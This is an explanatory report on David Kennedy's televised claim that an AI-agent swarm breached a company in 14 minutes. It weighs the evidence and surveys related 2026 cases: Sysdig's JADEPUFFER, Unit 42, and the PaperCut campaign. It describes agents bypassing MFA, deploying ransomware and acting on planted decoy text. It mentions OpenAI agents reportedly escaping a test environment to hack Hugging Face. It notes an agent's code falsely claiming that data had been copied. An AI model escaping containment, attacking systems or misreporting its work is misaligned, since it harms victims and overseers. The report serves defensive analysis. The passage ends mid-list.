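# David Kennedy's account of an AI attack on a company in 14 minutes

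## What David Kennedy said on CNN

On the evening of 19 November 2026, the American security expert David Kennedy described on CNN's *Erin Burnett OutFront* a break-in at a company that had called him for help that morning. He said AI agents had entered the company's systems with valid passwords, got past its two-factor authentication, copied data and encrypted the file system in 14 minutes, and that the company took about four and a half hours to notice. Kennedy did not name the company, and no independent source has verified his account.

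An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions and carries them out with software tools. Someone gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a scanner that looks for weak points in a network. The model picks an action, a tool performs it, and the model uses the result to pick its next action. An ordinary automated script mostly follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Many agents can work on one target at the same time, and CNN called the attackers in this incident an "agent swarm".

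Two-factor authentication, also called multi-factor authentication or MFA, requires a second proof of identity at login besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It exists because passwords leak, and an intruder who logs in with a real user's name and password, known as valid credentials, looks much like an employee. The second check should stop the intruder.

Ransomware makes a victim's files unreadable by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Many ransomware gangs copy data out of the network before they encrypt the files. Security reports call this copying exfiltration, but this report uses the plainer term "data theft". A victim with good backups can restore the files without paying, but backups don't help if the gang threatens to publish the stolen data.

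### Who Kennedy is

Kennedy is a former US Marine who worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. He was later chief security officer of Diebold, a maker of cash machines, and has testified before Congress, according to *Dave Kennedy*, a profile by the email security company Abnormal AI. In 2012 he founded TrustedSec, a security consultancy. He also co-wrote a well-known handbook on penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find the weak spots before a criminal does.

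Kennedy founded his second company, Binary Defense, in 2014. It watches its customers' networks around the clock and responds when something looks wrong. In May 2026 he took over as its chief executive to lead the development of NightBeacon, a product that uses AI agents to detect, investigate and respond to attacks. In the press release, which the trade site TechIntelPro carried as *Binary Defense Founder Dave Kennedy Returns as CEO for AI Era* (2026), he argued that companies "cannot afford to operate at anything less than machine speed".

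An attack that takes 14 minutes, against a company that needs four and a half hours to notice it, illustrates that pitch almost perfectly. Kennedy has a commercial interest in the lesson viewers would draw, and reports of the interview cover his years at the NSA more than they cover NightBeacon. That is not a reason to think he made the story up. A company might well phone someone with his history the morning after a breach, and people who sell defences against a threat often see more of it than anyone else.

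He also appears on television often. TrustedSec's *Stories and news appearances* lists him on CNN discussing calls for global regulation of AI and on Fox Business discussing what AI does for hackers. In July he explained on CNBC how OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The firm posted that appearance as *OpenAI Agents Hack Hugging Face* (2026). TrustedSec has since joined the Daybreak Defense Network, a network of security firms around OpenAI, and plans to build OpenAI's models into its consulting.

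### The account

Kennedy's account runs as follows, in the order of the attack.

1. The attackers had valid credentials for the client's systems.
2. "Over 30 different types of agents" probed the client's infrastructure at the same time.
3. The agents found a flaw in the way the client's application used two-factor authentication, and got past the check.
4. They took a "substantial amount of data".
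5. They launched ransomware, which encrypted the entire file system.

Kennedy said the whole attack took 14 minutes. The company did not notice it for about four and a half hours, until an outage alerted the staff. Systems had begun to throw errors and restart, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*, an entry in a public register of AI incidents. No alarm about the login or the copying of data seems to have reached anyone in time.

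Some of the wording is ambiguous. "Types of agents" could mean agents built on different language models, different programs around the same model, or one program with thirty-odd different jobs. The last needs only one well-organised attacker with access to one model, while the first suggests someone who took the trouble to assemble a collection of models. "The entire file system" is also ambiguous. A file system is the structure in which a computer or a shared store keeps its files, and most companies have many of them. Encrypting one large shared store in a few minutes is a much smaller job than encrypting every machine in a business, and the published wording fits either.

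Kennedy attributed the third step to a flaw in how the client's application handled the second check. He did not claim that the agents had defeated two-factor authentication in general.

Kennedy's client had called that morning and was not one his firm monitors around the clock. This meant that his monitoring service had not missed the attack, but also that his people were not watching the network while it ran. They had to piece together the 14 minutes afterwards from traces left on the client's systems and from what the client told them, which affects how much weight the details can bear. By the time of the broadcast, Kennedy had had the case for less than a day, and the incident response, the work of investigating, containing and repairing a breach, was still going on. The client had agreed to let him describe it on condition of anonymity, which explains why the account gives precise timings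 but nothing an outsider could check.

### The date, and how the story changed in retelling

The interview aired on CNN's *OutFront* on Thursday 19 November. Bureau of AI dates it to Friday 20 November, based on a social media post by the programme's own account. But the article on which the register relies, International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026), went online at 10:38 GMT on Friday, which is 5:38 am in New York. *OutFront* airs from 7 to 8 pm Eastern time, as the transcript of the 10 June edition shows (CNN's *Erin Burnett Outfront*, 2026), so Friday's programme was still more than thirteen hours away. The error probably comes from the time difference, since 7 pm in New York is midnight in London and a clip posted during Thursday's programme would already be dated Friday in GMT.

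CNN publishes transcripts of *OutFront*, but none has been found for 19 November. Most people who have read about the incident probably read someone else's summary, and the summaries have become less faithful to what Kennedy said.

The clearest case is the number of agents. International Business Times UK kept Kennedy's meaning in the body of its article, which describes more than 30 types of agents that probed the client's infrastructure. But the subheading has "more than 30 AI agents" exploiting the flaw. That number is correct as a minimum, since thirty types at work at once means at least thirty agents, but readers will take it as a count. Kennedy gave no count, and there may have been thirty agents or thousands. The subheading also has all the agents exploiting the flaw, which is harder to picture than many types of agents probing a network and one of them perhaps finding a way in.

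Bureau of AI also gives the events in a different order. In Kennedy's account, the attackers already had valid credentials when they started, whereas Bureau of AI puts the probing first and the credentials second, so a reader may think the agents obtained the passwords during the 14 minutes. The article credits the headline phrase about living on borrowed time to a cybersecurity journalist, not to Kennedy. The journalist is evidently Nicole Perlroth, whose name appears with his and Burnett's in the label of the article's picture.

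None of these retellings adds evidence beyond Kennedy's own account. Bureau of AI's register cites only the International Business Times UK article, which reports what Kennedy said on television. Bureau of AI grades the evidence as press reporting only, but it rates the severity at four out of five and classifies the case as an incident in which an AI system led to actual harm.

### The week of the broadcast

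Kennedy was on CNN to discuss a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that had led to a nationwide grounding of flights, at the end of a week of outages. The grounding was the longest in 25 years, and outages between 11 and 17 November also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026). On the Monday, when delays to Chase transfers followed the other failures, CNN's Dave Goldman complained on air, "Nothing seems to work anymore" (Raw Story, *'We're doing this again?'*, 2026). On the Tuesday the mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, attacked the federal government's response and called officials' remarks "far from what many wanted to hear" (Norman-Diamond, *Mamdani takes swipe at Trump administration's response to tech outages*, 2026).

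The national cyber director, the White House official who advises the president on computer security, had also left. Kennedy suggested that these events were connected.

According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were related or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The only connection an official drew with AI was indirect. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on hurried patching, which can itself break things. Organisations are hurrying to install patches because AI tools have been finding software flaws at a great rate.

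Kennedy had a weaker basis for his suggestion about the outages than for his account of the client. He had been called in to investigate the client's breach and could have seen its systems. He commented on the outages as an outsider, at odds with the people who ran the affected systems and without public evidence for the link. The client's staff also discovered their attack through an outage, which makes the two cases easy to confuse, but no published report places the client among the organisations in the news that week.

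### What is not public

Neither Kennedy nor TrustedSec appears to have added anything since. On 28 November the newest entry at the top of TrustedSec's list was the CNN interview about the FAA grounding, and the 14-minute attack was not among the recent items. The gaps in the account are accordingly the same as on the night of the broadcast:

- the company;
- the attacker. Bureau of AI files the case under people using AI as a tool, which is the natural assumption, but the same entry notes that nobody has reported who ran the agents;
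- the AI models and the tools that the agents used;
- the flaw itself, beyond the fact that it lay in how the application handled the second check;
- how much data the attackers took, and of what kind;
- the ransom, including whether the attackers asked for one;
- when the 14 minutes began.

Kennedy gave no date or time of day for the attack. If the client called soon after noticing the outage, the agents were probably at work during the night or early morning of 19 November, but he did not say how long the client waited before calling. He also did not say when the 14 minutes began. According to the published summaries, the agents explored an unfamiliar network, found a flaw, took the data and encrypted the files, all within the 14 minutes. If he was counting from the successful login, the exploring could have gone on for days beforehand, and the feat would be much less impressive.

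## Valid passwords and the two-factor flaw

The attackers in Kennedy's account began with valid passwords. He said that some criminal groups collect and sell logins, and others buy them to carry out attacks. Researchers have documented this trade well, so the valid passwords are the least surprising part of his account.

### The trade in stolen logins

Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other login data from infected computers. The resulting collections are enormous, and most of the data is of no use to any particular buyer, so some sellers now search it on request. Researchers at the security firm Flare analysed 470 underground forum posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found sellers who will look up logins for a named company, a platform or a type of account, according to SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential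 searches from infostealer data* (2026). Buyers often receive duplicates or logins that don't work.

Initial access brokers break into a company's network themselves and sell the access to whoever will run the attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*, gives prices from the threat intelligence firm ZeroFox. Basic access cost about $1,427 on average in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. The credentials of a domain administrator, who controls a company's whole Windows network, cost about $8,000 on average.

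The brokers have also become harder to watch. Authorities seized two of their main forums, XSS in July 2025 and RAMP in January 2026, and much of the business moved to private channels. Public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 a year later. ZeroFox's researchers don't think the drop means less crime. Ransomware and extortion gangs claimed about 718 victims a month through October 2026, up from roughly 573 a month in 2025. When brokers sell over encrypted messengers, defenders lose the public listings that used to give them some warning that an attack might follow.

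If Kennedy's attackers bought their credentials, the 14 minutes exclude the time someone else spent stealing them. Buying a login also takes no AI and very little skill. The type of account matters too, because an ordinary employee's account shouldn't allow anyone to encrypt an entire file system. Attackers who started from one would have had to gain higher privileges, while an administrator's account might have given them most of what they needed at once. Nobody has reported which type it was or where the passwords came from.

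### How many ransomware attacks begin with a login

The 79% figure in circulation comes from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Sophos, a British security company, commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, conducted between January and March 2026. Their organisations had between 100 and 5,000 employees and had all been hit by ransomware in the previous year. The figures therefore reflect what these leaders believe happened, which is not always what an investigator would find.

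Sophos wrote that 79% of attacks "started with an identity-based approach", which covers both attackers who already had credentials and those who set out to get some. Hornung, Bryan and Andre, in *AI Ran Its Own Hack, Fairlife Milk Halted*, a podcast episode for business owners, restated this as the much stronger claim that 79% of attacks started "with a stolen login".

In the Sophos survey's list of root causes, malicious emails account for 26% of attacks, phishing for 24%, compromised credentials for 23% and brute force, meaning automated guessing of passwords, for 6%. These add up to exactly 79%, so this is almost certainly how Sophos arrived at the number. Exploited software flaws make up another 18%. But a malicious email can simply carry a harmful attachment, so the 79% may include attacks in which no one had stolen a login beforehand.

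The 23% figure is therefore the closest match to Kennedy's account. It probably understates how often attackers log in with a real user's password, because a manager whose employee typed a password into a fake page may well have answered "phishing". The true share is somewhere between 23% and 79%, and the survey data don't support a much narrower range.

Firms that investigate breaches report higher figures than 23%. According to Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), 47% of ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026 began with compromised credentials, down from 67% in the previous quarter, while the share that began with a flaw in an internet-facing service doubled to 28%. Beazley Security's cases are not a random sample either, since it works on breaches at companies that hold cyber insurance, among others, and the twenty-point drop is a reason not to rely heavily on any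 single quarter. Still, stolen credentials were the most common starting point in both quarters, so an attack that starts with a valid password is ordinary in that respect.

### What the 97% means

People also quote Sophos's finding that 97% of victims whose attack began with compromised credentials already had two-factor authentication. The figure is based on 503 respondents, and Sophos again worded it more loosely than the retellings do, as two-factor authentication "enabled in some capacity" at the time of the attack. Hornung and his co-hosts concluded that attackers are getting past regular two-factor authentication, which may be true in many of the cases. But the survey asked which methods the organisation had enabled, and an organisation can have two-factor authentication on its email and none on the old remote-access system that the intruder used.

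Sophos attributes the figure mainly to gaps in two-factor coverage. In a separate analysis of 661 cases its staff had handled, 59% lacked two-factor authentication where it mattered. Online service accounts often had it, while firewall consoles, older applications and virtual private networks, which let staff connect from outside, did not.

The survey's passkey figure supports this reading. Of the 503 victims, 51% had passkeys, a kind of login that is very hard to phish. It seems much more likely that attackers came in through a login that passkeys didn't cover than that they defeated passkeys at anything like that rate. The 97% figure also has no comparison group. If nearly every organisation of this size now has two-factor authentication somewhere, nearly every victim will have it too, however well it works.

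According to Kennedy, the client's application did have a second check, and the agents got past it. This makes the case less typical than the 97% would suggest, although the entry point was a common one. Among the attacks in Sophos' survey that began with compromised credentials, 46% started in an application or system exposed to the internet, more than anywhere else.

### Three ways to get past the second check

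People use "bypassed two-factor authentication" for at least three different events, and they have different consequences for everybody else.

A company usually buys its two-factor authentication from a specialist. If the product itself has a flaw that lets intruders through, every customer is exposed at once and needs to hear about it and install a fix.

**A user is tricked.** The technology works as intended, but a real user completes the check for the attacker. Beazley Security saw many such cases in the third quarter, including some in which victims approved an attacker's sign-in on Microsoft's genuine login page. In a similar attack, criminals steal a session token, which a browser stores after its user logs in so that the user doesn't have to prove who they are on every page. An attacker with a stolen token doesn't have to pass the second check. ZeroFox's researchers expect criminals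 to offer more of these tokens for sale, according to Pogorelec.

**The application misapplies the check.** The authentication product only checks whether a person has given a valid second proof. The application has to run that check wherever it matters and refuse entry to anyone who fails it. The developers who write that part can make a logic error even though the product is sound and the user has done nothing wrong.

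Kennedy's account points to a misapplied two-factor check. International Business Times UK reported that the agents identified "a flaw in the way the company's application handled two-factor authentication". That phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, and this reading depends heavily on its wording, but it does not seem to describe a tricked employee or a broken authentication product.

If the paraphrase is accurate, the direct danger to others is narrower than the headlines suggested, because a mistake in one company's application doesn't make other companies' applications vulnerable. Bureau of AI warns that any organisation relying on two-factor authentication as its last line of defence "could be attacked the same way". This is true in the loose sense that other applications will have their own mistakes.

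The categories can overlap, as a case from May 2026 shows. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a flaw that let someone with valid credentials skip the second check in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The flaw was a logic error in how the tool applied the check, much like the one Kennedy described. But it endangered all of the many organisations that run the tool, as a broken authentication product would have done. "The client's application" could mean software that the client wrote or bought, and nobody has said which.

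### Paul Walsh's objection

Paul Walsh has objected to the account by asking which product the attackers breached and where the technical evidence is.

Walsh's question about the product is a good one if the client bought the software. The vendor ought then to be issuing a warning, silence from every vendor would count against the story, and other companies may be running software with the same flaw today. If the client wrote the application itself, there is no vendor to name and no other customer to warn, and identifying the application would come close to identifying a client whom Kennedy had promised anonymity. In that case, the absence of a named product isn't evidence against him.

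The distinction doesn't provide the evidence requested. Kennedy has published no records from the client's systems and has described only the general location of the flaw, and the client hasn't commented publicly. This was reasonable enough on the evening of the broadcast, since the client might not yet have fixed the flaw and a detailed description could have helped another attacker.

That excuse weakens with time, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has shown how much one can publish without exposing a victim. Its analysts withheld the tool's name and worked with the vendor on disclosure. But they described the type of software and the type of error, said that an attacker first needed valid credentials, and explained why they had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the error. A similarly detailed account of the client's flaw would answer much of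 Walsh's objection without naming anybody.

### If the agents found the flaw themselves

Kennedy said the agents found the flaw, but the published account leaves open whether anyone already knew about it. The attackers might have learned of it in advance and sent the agents to use it. It might have been a published flaw in a component the client hadn't updated, or a weakness the client's staff had noted but not fixed. That last possibility is plausible. When Sophos asked ransomware victims why the attacks had succeeded, 36.0% cited a security gap they had known about and 36.3% cited one they hadn't (they could give several reasons).

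The agents could also quite plausibly have discovered the flaw on the spot. The flaw in Google's case was new to the tool's developers, and Google's analysts explain why language models are suited to finding this kind of error. Older automated tools look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of input. A misapplied check causes neither, because the program runs exactly as written. A language model can read the code, infer what the developer intended, and notice an exception that defeats that purpose.

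This may not apply to Kennedy's client, for two reasons. First, anyone can read an open-source tool's code, but agents that reach a private company's login page with a password may have to work out the logic from how the application behaves. Second, Google's analysts found in the same report that leading models still struggled with large companies' complicated rules about who may do what, though that assessment is from May, more than half a year ago.

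A closer match came in October, when an AI agent built by the security firm Reflectiz got past the one-time code on an insurance company's live login in a test the insurer had authorised, according to The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026). This is a vendor's success story about its own product, so it is weak evidence of how often such agents succeed. But it shows that an agent can do to a real company's login roughly what Kennedy described.

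If the agents did find the client's flaw unaided, the main lesson would be that finding such flaws no longer takes much expert time. A flaw peculiar to one company's application used to be partly protected by obscurity, because an expert had to spend time studying that company, and few criminals would have thought most companies worth the trouble. Agents that can search a great many companies with little human effort remove much of that protection. I think most defenders would agree that this would matter more than the speed, since a flaw found in a day is nearly as useful to a thief as one found in a minute.

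This flaw would not mean that two-factor authentication has stopped working. Penetration testers routinely look for misapplied checks, so finding one would not show that the agents did something a competent human could not. Nor would it show that the agents ran the whole attack without direction, since a person could have chosen the target, supplied the password and pointed them at the login.

### What would have helped

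Much of the current advice addresses attacks that trick users. Beazley Security recommends passkeys, which replace the typed code with a cryptographic key on the user's device. The key works only with the genuine site, so a fake page can't capture anything usable. Beazley Security estimates that passkeys, combined with limits on which devices may log in and a block on one little-needed sign-in method, would have prevented most of the identity-based attacks it handled in the third quarter.

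Passkeys might not have helped Kennedy's client. If an application can be made to skip the second proof, it is equally open whether that proof is a passkey or a code from a phone. Bureau of AI advises testing how applications enforce two-factor authentication, not only whether it is switched on. To do this, the company gives a tester a valid password but no second proof, and the tester tries every route into the application. The company has to repeat the test when the application changes, because a new feature can reopen a route that was closed in the last test.

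## How investigators recognise AI agents in an attack

Kennedy said over 30 types of agents probed his client's systems. He did not say how his team knew they were AI agents, or how it told one type from another. Neither is easy to work out from the traces left on a victim's systems.

### What a victim can see

A server's log typically records each request on one line, with the time, the network address it came from and what was requested. An investigator can't tell from this who or what composed the request. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, call the defender's position "blind and passive". The defender sees the requests that reach the target and, if the intruder gets far enough, the commands that run on it. The defender can't see the agent's instructions or the model's replies, because they stay on the attacker's side.

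A review of research on decoy systems, *SoK* (2025), sorts attackers into prescripted bots, autonomous AI agents and skilled humans. To show that AI agents carried out an attack, an investigator has to rule out the other two. Speed can rule out a person at a keyboard, but not a script, which is usually faster than an agent. Parallel activity can't rule out a script either, since ordinary scanning scripts have long sent many probes at once. The best evidence against a script is that the intruder adapted to something the script's author could not have foreseen, so a convincing case needs both speed and adaptation.

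Timing alone is weak evidence of an AI agent, and published guides disagree about what an agent's timing looks like. The security company LimaCharlie describes agents as "fast but not metronomic", whereas trackr.live's *Countering Adversary AI Agents That Run the Whole Operation* says an agent produces "a metronome". The two may be comparing agents with different things. A language model takes longer over some actions than others, so an agent could look irregular compared with a script but regular compared with a person who stops to think.

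The labels on traffic don't help investigators much in recognising AI agents. According to HUMAN Security, which detects automated traffic, AI agents often reuse familiar automation techniques and change how they present themselves between sessions. Some run inside full browsers that closely resemble a real user's.

If the intruder left code behind, its style may show that a language model wrote it. ReliaQuest, another security company, lists curly quotation marks, stray formatting marks, emojis and heavy commenting in very simple code as signs. But a human criminal can ask a chatbot for a script and run it by hand. Trend Micro distinguishes an AI that assists a criminal from one that acts as the operator. Kennedy described AI operators, but the style of the code can't establish that an AI carried out the attack.

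Investigators can also mistake the victim's own AI for the attacker's. Sophos found that AI coding agents in ordinary use set off detection rules meant for intruders. One widely used add-on lets an agent control a web browser by a process that includes decrypting sensitive data stored there, much as an infostealer would. A company whose developers use such tools will have traces of AI agents on its machines even if nobody has attacked it.

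### What "types of agents" could mean

Kennedy's team would have needed different evidence depending on whether the types were roles, models or tools.

Investigators could group the requests in ordinary logs by purpose, such as mapping the network or testing logins, and infer a role from each group. But a conventional hacking toolkit with thirty modules might leave thirty such groups too, so the grouping would not show that AI was involved.

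Telling one model from another is much harder. Pasquini and colleagues did it with decoy services that required an attacking agent to give clues about its model. For example, a decoy might require a written record of a change before it released a password. Models word and organise such texts differently and include different details, so the researchers compared each text with samples from known models. Some decoys also asked for the model's name as part of a routine connection, and agents often supplied it. Using both the writing and the stated names, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. When they told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

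The same paper describes an earlier system, Trace, that used only the commands an agent ran on a decoy machine. It named the right family of models in 98% of sessions, though it chose among only seven models and was tested in one scenario. A victim whose machines recorded the intruder's commands might therefore learn something about the model afterwards.

Errors matter a great deal when counting types. Suppose a method misidentifies the model one time in ten, and an investigator applies it to hundreds of sessions. The results could easily list several models even if a single model ran every session.

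"Types" could also mean different harnesses, the programs around the model. The same researchers identified harnesses by indirect effects, such as how long a harness waited for a slow reply and whether it ran several actions at once. They identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, again using traps they had set in advance. Nobody has reported that Kennedy's client had such traps.

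A number like 30 could also come from counting "user agents", the labels that web requests normally carry to name the browser or program that sent them. The sender can write anything in this label, so thirty different user agents in a log don't show that any AI agent was involved. Nothing published suggests that Kennedy's team counted this way, and someone with his experience is unlikely to confuse the two. Still, the number means little until he explains what his team counted.

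If Kennedy meant models or harnesses, his team told apart more of them in under a day than these researchers tried to with prepared decoys. The number is unremarkable if he meant roles, which makes that the easiest reading to accept, but this doesn't show that it's what he meant.

### The JADEPUFFER case

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published what it assessed to be the first documented case of ransomware driven from start to finish by a language model. Sysdig called the operator JADEPUFFER. The intruder entered through an exposed server that ran a tool for building AI applications, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, destroyed the originals along with other databases, and left a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, explained why the company thought an AI agent was responsible.

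One sign of AI involvement was the comments in the intruder's payloads, the pieces of code it sent to the victims' machines to run. The comments explained the purpose of each step and identified the databases likely to yield the highest return. Clark argues that people don't annotate throwaway code this way, while language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for each payload and pasted it in.

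The intruder's response to a failed login is better evidence. It had created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at once. After another 19 seconds it sent a 15-line correction that fixed the cause, and the next login worked. A person would have struggled to find the cause and write the correction in 31 seconds, and while a script could have retried sooner, it could only have done so in ways its author had foreseen. Clark reports that the intruder responded to several other failures in the same operation with corrections specific to each problem.

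A person could still conceivably relay error messages to a chatbot and paste back the answers within half a minute, but would be much less likely to keep that up through more than 600 payloads in a short time. The number alone would be weak evidence, since a simple scanner can send 600 requests in seconds. It matters here because Sysdig judged the payloads to be distinct and purposeful.

Sysdig had also planted text for intruders to find. Clark explained in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an August interview on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that his team can hide the location of a resource in ordinary paragraphs, encode them and even write them in rare languages. A script that searches for addresses can't extract the location from such text, but an AI agent can decode the paragraph, work out the location and go there. Sysdig saw the intruder act on planted text in sessions weeks apart.

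Clark treats this as direct confirmation of a language model and the volume of activity as indirect confirmation. The puzzle does seem to rule out a script, but a patient person with a translation tool could also solve it, so the case for an AI rather than a human operator still rests on speed. Sysdig had also prepared the text before the intruder read it, which an investigator who arrives after the attack can't do.

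### What Sysdig could not establish

Sysdig's report was fairly open about its gaps, but several of them disappeared in later accounts of the case.

The intruder logged in to the database server with the credentials of the server's most powerful account. Sysdig did not see the intruder collect them from the victim's systems, and its report lists their origin as unknown. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* took this as a sign that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* went further and reported that, according to a clarification from Clark, a human had found them. The published evidence shows only that the credentials came from outside the observed activity, though a human may well have found them, and Clark may have told reporters more than he wrote.

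Sysdig also could not confirm that anyone had stolen the data. The intruder's code contained a comment that the databases had already been copied to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of the copy. Clark calls the comment the agent's own assertion, yet CyberScoop quotes him referring to the server "used for the stolen data", as if the theft were confirmed. Such a comment is poor evidence because a language model can write that it has finished a job it never did.

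The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout the currency's technical documentation, so a language model could have reproduced it from its training data. It also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions. Either the model made up the payment details, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator uses that wallet. Sysdig could not tell which, so it overstated the address's value by listing it among its four main lines of evidence for AI.

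Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, later said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the identical wallet helped the company connect this attack to a second one. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* covers that later attack, on the same initial server. But if the wallet address came from training data, two unrelated criminals using similar models could both have got it. Clark said in the same interview that the attacks also shared a network address, which is a more useful link.

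It is also unclear how many models took part. CyberScoop reports that Sysdig found evidence of several, and adds that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini services. Sysdig's own report lists those keys among the things the intruder searched for on the victim's server. The intruder may have wanted to steal and use the keys, and need not have run all four companies' models during the attack. Clark wrote that his team could not see the agent's configuration. If Kennedy's team inferred types of agents from similar traces, it could have made the same mistake.

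"Start to finish" also needs qualifying, because Clark told CyberScoop that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes no one who disputes the role of AI. But the article reports the view of Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, that a distinctly unskilled person was directing the model. One sign was that nobody had kept the key needed to decrypt the files, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying.

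### The Unit 42 case

Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case that resembles Kennedy's more closely, a ransomware attack on an unnamed company's network. Its report, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, gives technical reasons for thinking that the attacker used AI agents, and cites the attacker's own claim to have used them.

The investigators saw parallel calls to several advanced AI models. They also found structured notes that carried information between agents and between sessions, and custom scripts that they judged with high confidence to be AI-generated.

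The notes are particularly good evidence of an AI agent. A language model has no memory of previous sessions unless someone supplies it, so people who build agents commonly have them write down their findings for the next agent to read. A conventional script generally doesn't need such notes. But the company's own developers may use coding agents that keep similar files, so an investigator would have to connect the notes to the intruder's activity before relying on them.

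A victim can't normally see an attacker's calls to a model. Unit 42 does not explain where it saw these, but the likely source is records in the victim's own cloud account. The attacker stole keys to the company's cloud services and used the company's AI models for later stages of the attack, so calls to those models would have gone through that account. If so, this attacker exposed a part of the operation that the attacker Kennedy described may have kept on machines his client never had access to.

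During negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used advanced AI models and agent software built for attacks. This statement would be worth little on its own, because criminals have reason to exaggerate when a victim who believes that an unstoppable machine has broken in may pay sooner. But it is useful support for the technical traces, because the attacker described the same kind of set-up that the investigators had found.

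The attack took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed around two weeks for an attack on this scale. The report does not explain how the team made that estimate, and a well-prepared gang with good scripts might need less time. The comparison is more persuasive because the attacker used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, rather than repeating one scripted technique quickly.

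A person remained in charge of the attack that Unit 42 reported. Unit 42 writes at the start of its report that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but its diagram of the operation shows the human setting the objectives and making the consequential decisions. The agents carried out the work, shared results and changed their plans as they went. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) leaves the human out of its headline, although its summary correctly describes the agents as helping an attacker. Readers could also wrongly conclude from Kennedy's account that no person was involved, because he described what the agents did and nobody has identified the person or group behind them.

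The agents in this case had distinct roles. One mapped the company's internal services, while others searched its code for passwords. At the end, an agent followed the attacker's instructions to leave the victim an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited. The report's length isn't evidence of who did the hacking, because a human gang could have asked a chatbot to write it from their notes. But investigators could compare the report's findings with the company's logs.

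Unit 42 published no logs and didn't name the models or the attack software. It also promotes its own service against AI-driven attacks, so it has a commercial interest similar to Kennedy's. Outsiders have to trust that it saw what it described, but they can at least judge whether those observations would justify its conclusion, which isn't yet possible with Kennedy's account.

In another investigation, which Pasquini and colleagues cite, Unit 42 could identify both the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent, because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. With similar records, Kennedy's team could answer most questions about his thirty types, but it may never get them because that depends on the attacker being careless.

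### What would support Kennedy's description

These kinds of evidence would help to show that AI agents carried out the attack:

- **Fast, parallel activity.** Kennedy has given this, with simultaneous probing and a total time of 14 minutes. It counts against a person working by hand, but scripts can also work fast and in parallel.
- **Quick corrections that fit the obstacle.** Kennedy has given no example with times, as Sysdig did for the failed login. His statement that the agents found a flaw in the two-factor check points in this direction, unless the attackers already knew about the flaw.
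- **An explanation of the "over 30 types".** He has given the number, but not whether it refers to roles, models or tools, or how his team separated them.
- **A reaction to planted text.** He has reported none. Unless the client had set such a trap before the attack, this evidence does not exist.
- **Traces of the agents' own working.** He has not described any calls to models, notes between agents, session logs or self-explaining code. The client's machines may hold some of these even if the attackers' servers are out of reach.
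- **A statement from the attackers.** He has reported none, and nobody has said whether the client has been in contact with them.

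## Other companies attacked with AI agents in 2026

Before Kennedy went on CNN, security firms had described several campaigns in which AI agents broke into companies, and the FBI had issued an alert about one of the tools six days earlier. In most of these cases, a single attacker used agents to reach many victims. Kennedy described many agents aimed at one company, which is less common in the published cases.

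### The PaperCut campaign

The campaign with the most identified victims targeted PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage and charge for printing. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that on 31 August 2026 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to develop, test and carry out attacks on two flaws in the program. The attacker first built a private lab containing the vulnerable software. After breaking into it, they sent hundreds of agents against real servers.

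The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) reports that the attack compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Ticong's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (2026) reports that nearly half of the servers belonged to educational organisations.

The evidence for this campaign is fairly good. GreyNoise runs decoy systems that attract attacks, so it can study intruders without relying on victims' reports. Another security company, Blackpoint Cyber, reported on the campaign independently, and a third had flagged the same source of attacks the week before. GreyNoise also knew about the attacker's lab and a list of 28 countries the attacker meant to spare, although the agents hit some organisations in those countries anyway. Decoys alone are unlikely to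 have revealed the lab or the list, so GreyNoise had presumably seen some of the attacker's own files.

The Hacker News gives three timings from GreyNoise's research:

- just under four hours from an empty workspace to the first break-in at a real victim;
- 26 seconds to compromise at least 11 organisations, once the campaign had begun in earnest;
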